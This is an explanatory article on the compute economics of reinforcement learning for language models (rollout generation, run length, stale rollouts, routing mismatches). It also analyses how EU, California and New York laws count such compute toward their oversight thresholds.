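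Generating rollouts elsewhere greatly reduces the number of chips needed in the main cluster, but the cluster still does most of the arithmetic. Generation accounts for a quarter of RL's FLOP in the simple case, and the learning steps still need fast connections. The number of chips that can move elsewhere depends on how efficiently they generate rollouts. Cassano says that with ideal software, a run would need one generating chip for every three learning chips. Dzhulgakov says the conventional ratio is two generating chips for every learning chip. Microsoft AI's largest job had more than five generating chips for every learning chip.

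The learning steps also take time on the main cluster. Epoch AI reports that leading training runs have settled at about two months, because better chips and methods make a longer run outdated before it ends. Suppose pretraining alone takes two months and the same cluster then does RL's learning steps at the same utilization. Those steps are three-quarters of RL compute, so they add

2 months × 0.75 × *r*.

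That is two weeks at an RL share of 25%, six weeks at 50%, and eight and a half months at 85%. Generating every rollout elsewhere wouldn't shorten any of these times.

### How long tasks slow the run

In the strictest form of RL, a model can't start the next batch of rollouts until it has learned from the last one, however many chips the developer has. At 100 tokens per second, a rollout of a million tokens takes 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours. A thousand updates in strict sequence then take

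1,000 × 10,000 seconds ≈ 116 days,

even if learning is instantaneous and no tool ever keeps the model waiting.

Rollouts of this length are already in use. Composer 2 has a 200,000-token context window, but Cassano says Cursor trained it on tasks that run to millions of tokens. When the model nears that limit, it writes a summary of its work and continues from the summary. RL rewards summaries that lead to success.

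Faster generation would help, but it can reduce each chip's total output. A chip reads the model's parameters from memory once and uses them for many rollouts at the same time, so adding rollouts raises the total output, up to a point, but slows each one down. Epoch AI assumes that ordinary users will accept 35 tokens per second. At that speed, the thousand updates take 331 days.

Developers mostly get around the limit by generating rollouts and training the model at the same time. If the learning cluster makes an update every 10 minutes, a thousand updates take one week instead of 116 days. But by the time a 2.8-hour rollout finishes, the version of the model that started it is about 17 updates out of date.

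The delay a developer will accept therefore sets the minimum length of the run. If no rollout may be more than *k* updates old, each update must take at least 1/*k* as long as a rollout. The table uses *k* = 10.

| Tokens per rollout | Time for one rollout | 1,000 updates in strict sequence | With rollouts up to 10 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 1 million | 2.8 hours | 116 days | 12 days |
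| 10 million | 28 hours | 3.2 years | 116 days |

In the first row, learning would probably be the slower part, since Composer 2's updates took 5 to 15 minutes each. In the last row, the run would still take nearly four months with a ten-update delay. If tasks keep getting longer, developers will have to accept older rollouts, make fewer and larger updates, or find ways to score a task before it ends.

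Overlapping batches of rollouts requires more chips at once. If rollouts take 2.8 hours, a developer must keep about 17 batches in progress to supply an update every 10 minutes. The total amount of arithmetic stays the same, but the developer needs enough chips and memory to do it in a week.

The other drawback is that the model learns less accurately, because the scores describe what an older version of it did. Dzhulgakov guesses that this loses a few percent, far less than leaving about half the chips idle while they wait for the other half.

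The chips that generate rollouts and the chips that learn from them get slightly different results, which makes the problem worse. This happens partly because the two sets of chips add the same numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model such as Composer 2, a difference in the fifth decimal place can change which 8 of 384 subnetworks process a token. The learning chips might then adjust a subnetwork that played no part in the rollout. Cursor and Fireworks made the generating chips record which subnetworks they used so that the learning chips could use the same ones. Doing every addition in the same order would remove the differences entirely, but Dzhulgakov says it could make the system two or three times slower.

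Cursor also runs a form of RL without overlap, updating Composer every few hours based on signs that real users were happy or unhappy with the model's work. Cassano calls this inefficient because chips sit idle for long periods between updates. He expects these intervals to grow as users give the model longer tasks.

### How laws count the compute

The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight, so a large RL stage can bring a model under these rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ operations. A base model with DeepSeek-V3's pretraining would cross the EU threshold if RL made up 67% of total training compute. A base model pretrained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cross the California and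 New York threshold at 40%.

More and more models are near these compute thresholds. Epoch AI projected that the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP would rise from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030.

The AI Act lists pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what counts as training compute. It doesn't name RL, but RL plainly fits its broader definition. The European Commission's rule on private synthetic data should cover the compute used to generate rollouts, including discarded ones, because rollouts are text that a model writes and the developer keeps private. If the same developer trains the model further after release, the Commission treats the result as the same model.

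California's law is more explicit about RL and less so about data. Its count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or say explicitly that RL includes generating rollouts, though that is the natural reading. A model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining and 6 × 10²⁵ of RL is over the threshold, but it would be just under if the quarter of RL compute used for generation didn't count.

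The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also set a cost threshold of $100 million for the final training run. It covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. Amendments in 2026 brought the act's definitions close to California's. Both states impose their heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

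If a company obtains a base model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and adds 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of its own, nearly all of it RL, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the RL share is about 75%.

In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. This company used three times as much as the original, so it becomes a provider, and its model is far above the 10²⁵ line. A company that adds only RL reaches the one-third threshold when RL makes up 25% of the total training compute. That is also the best share under Ord's exchange rate, so a company that followed the formula would be exactly at the threshold.

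When a company can't find out or estimate how much compute went into the model it started from, the Commission substitutes a fixed amount. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model counts as a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't.

How California's law applies is less clear. The finished model is over 10²⁶ operations if the count includes the other company's pretraining. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train the model, and this company used only 9 × 10²⁵. Under a literal reading, the model is a frontier model that may have no frontier developer. A regulator could argue that the law requires developers to add the original run to their own modifications. If the company added another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of RL, its own compute would pass the threshold and it would be a frontier developer under either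 reading.

Composer 2.5 is a simpler case if Cursor's percentages refer to FLOP. Its total of at least 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the EU threshold, and Cursor added far more than a third of the original model's compute. The main open question is whether a model specialized in programming counts as general-purpose. The minimum of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is only a fifth of the American threshold.

The one-third rule also has a gap when several companies modify a model in turn. If each of three companies adds RL equal to 30% of the total compute used to train the model it received, and measures its addition against that model, none of them crosses the one-third threshold. Yet total training compute grows 2.2-fold, and RL's share reaches 54%.
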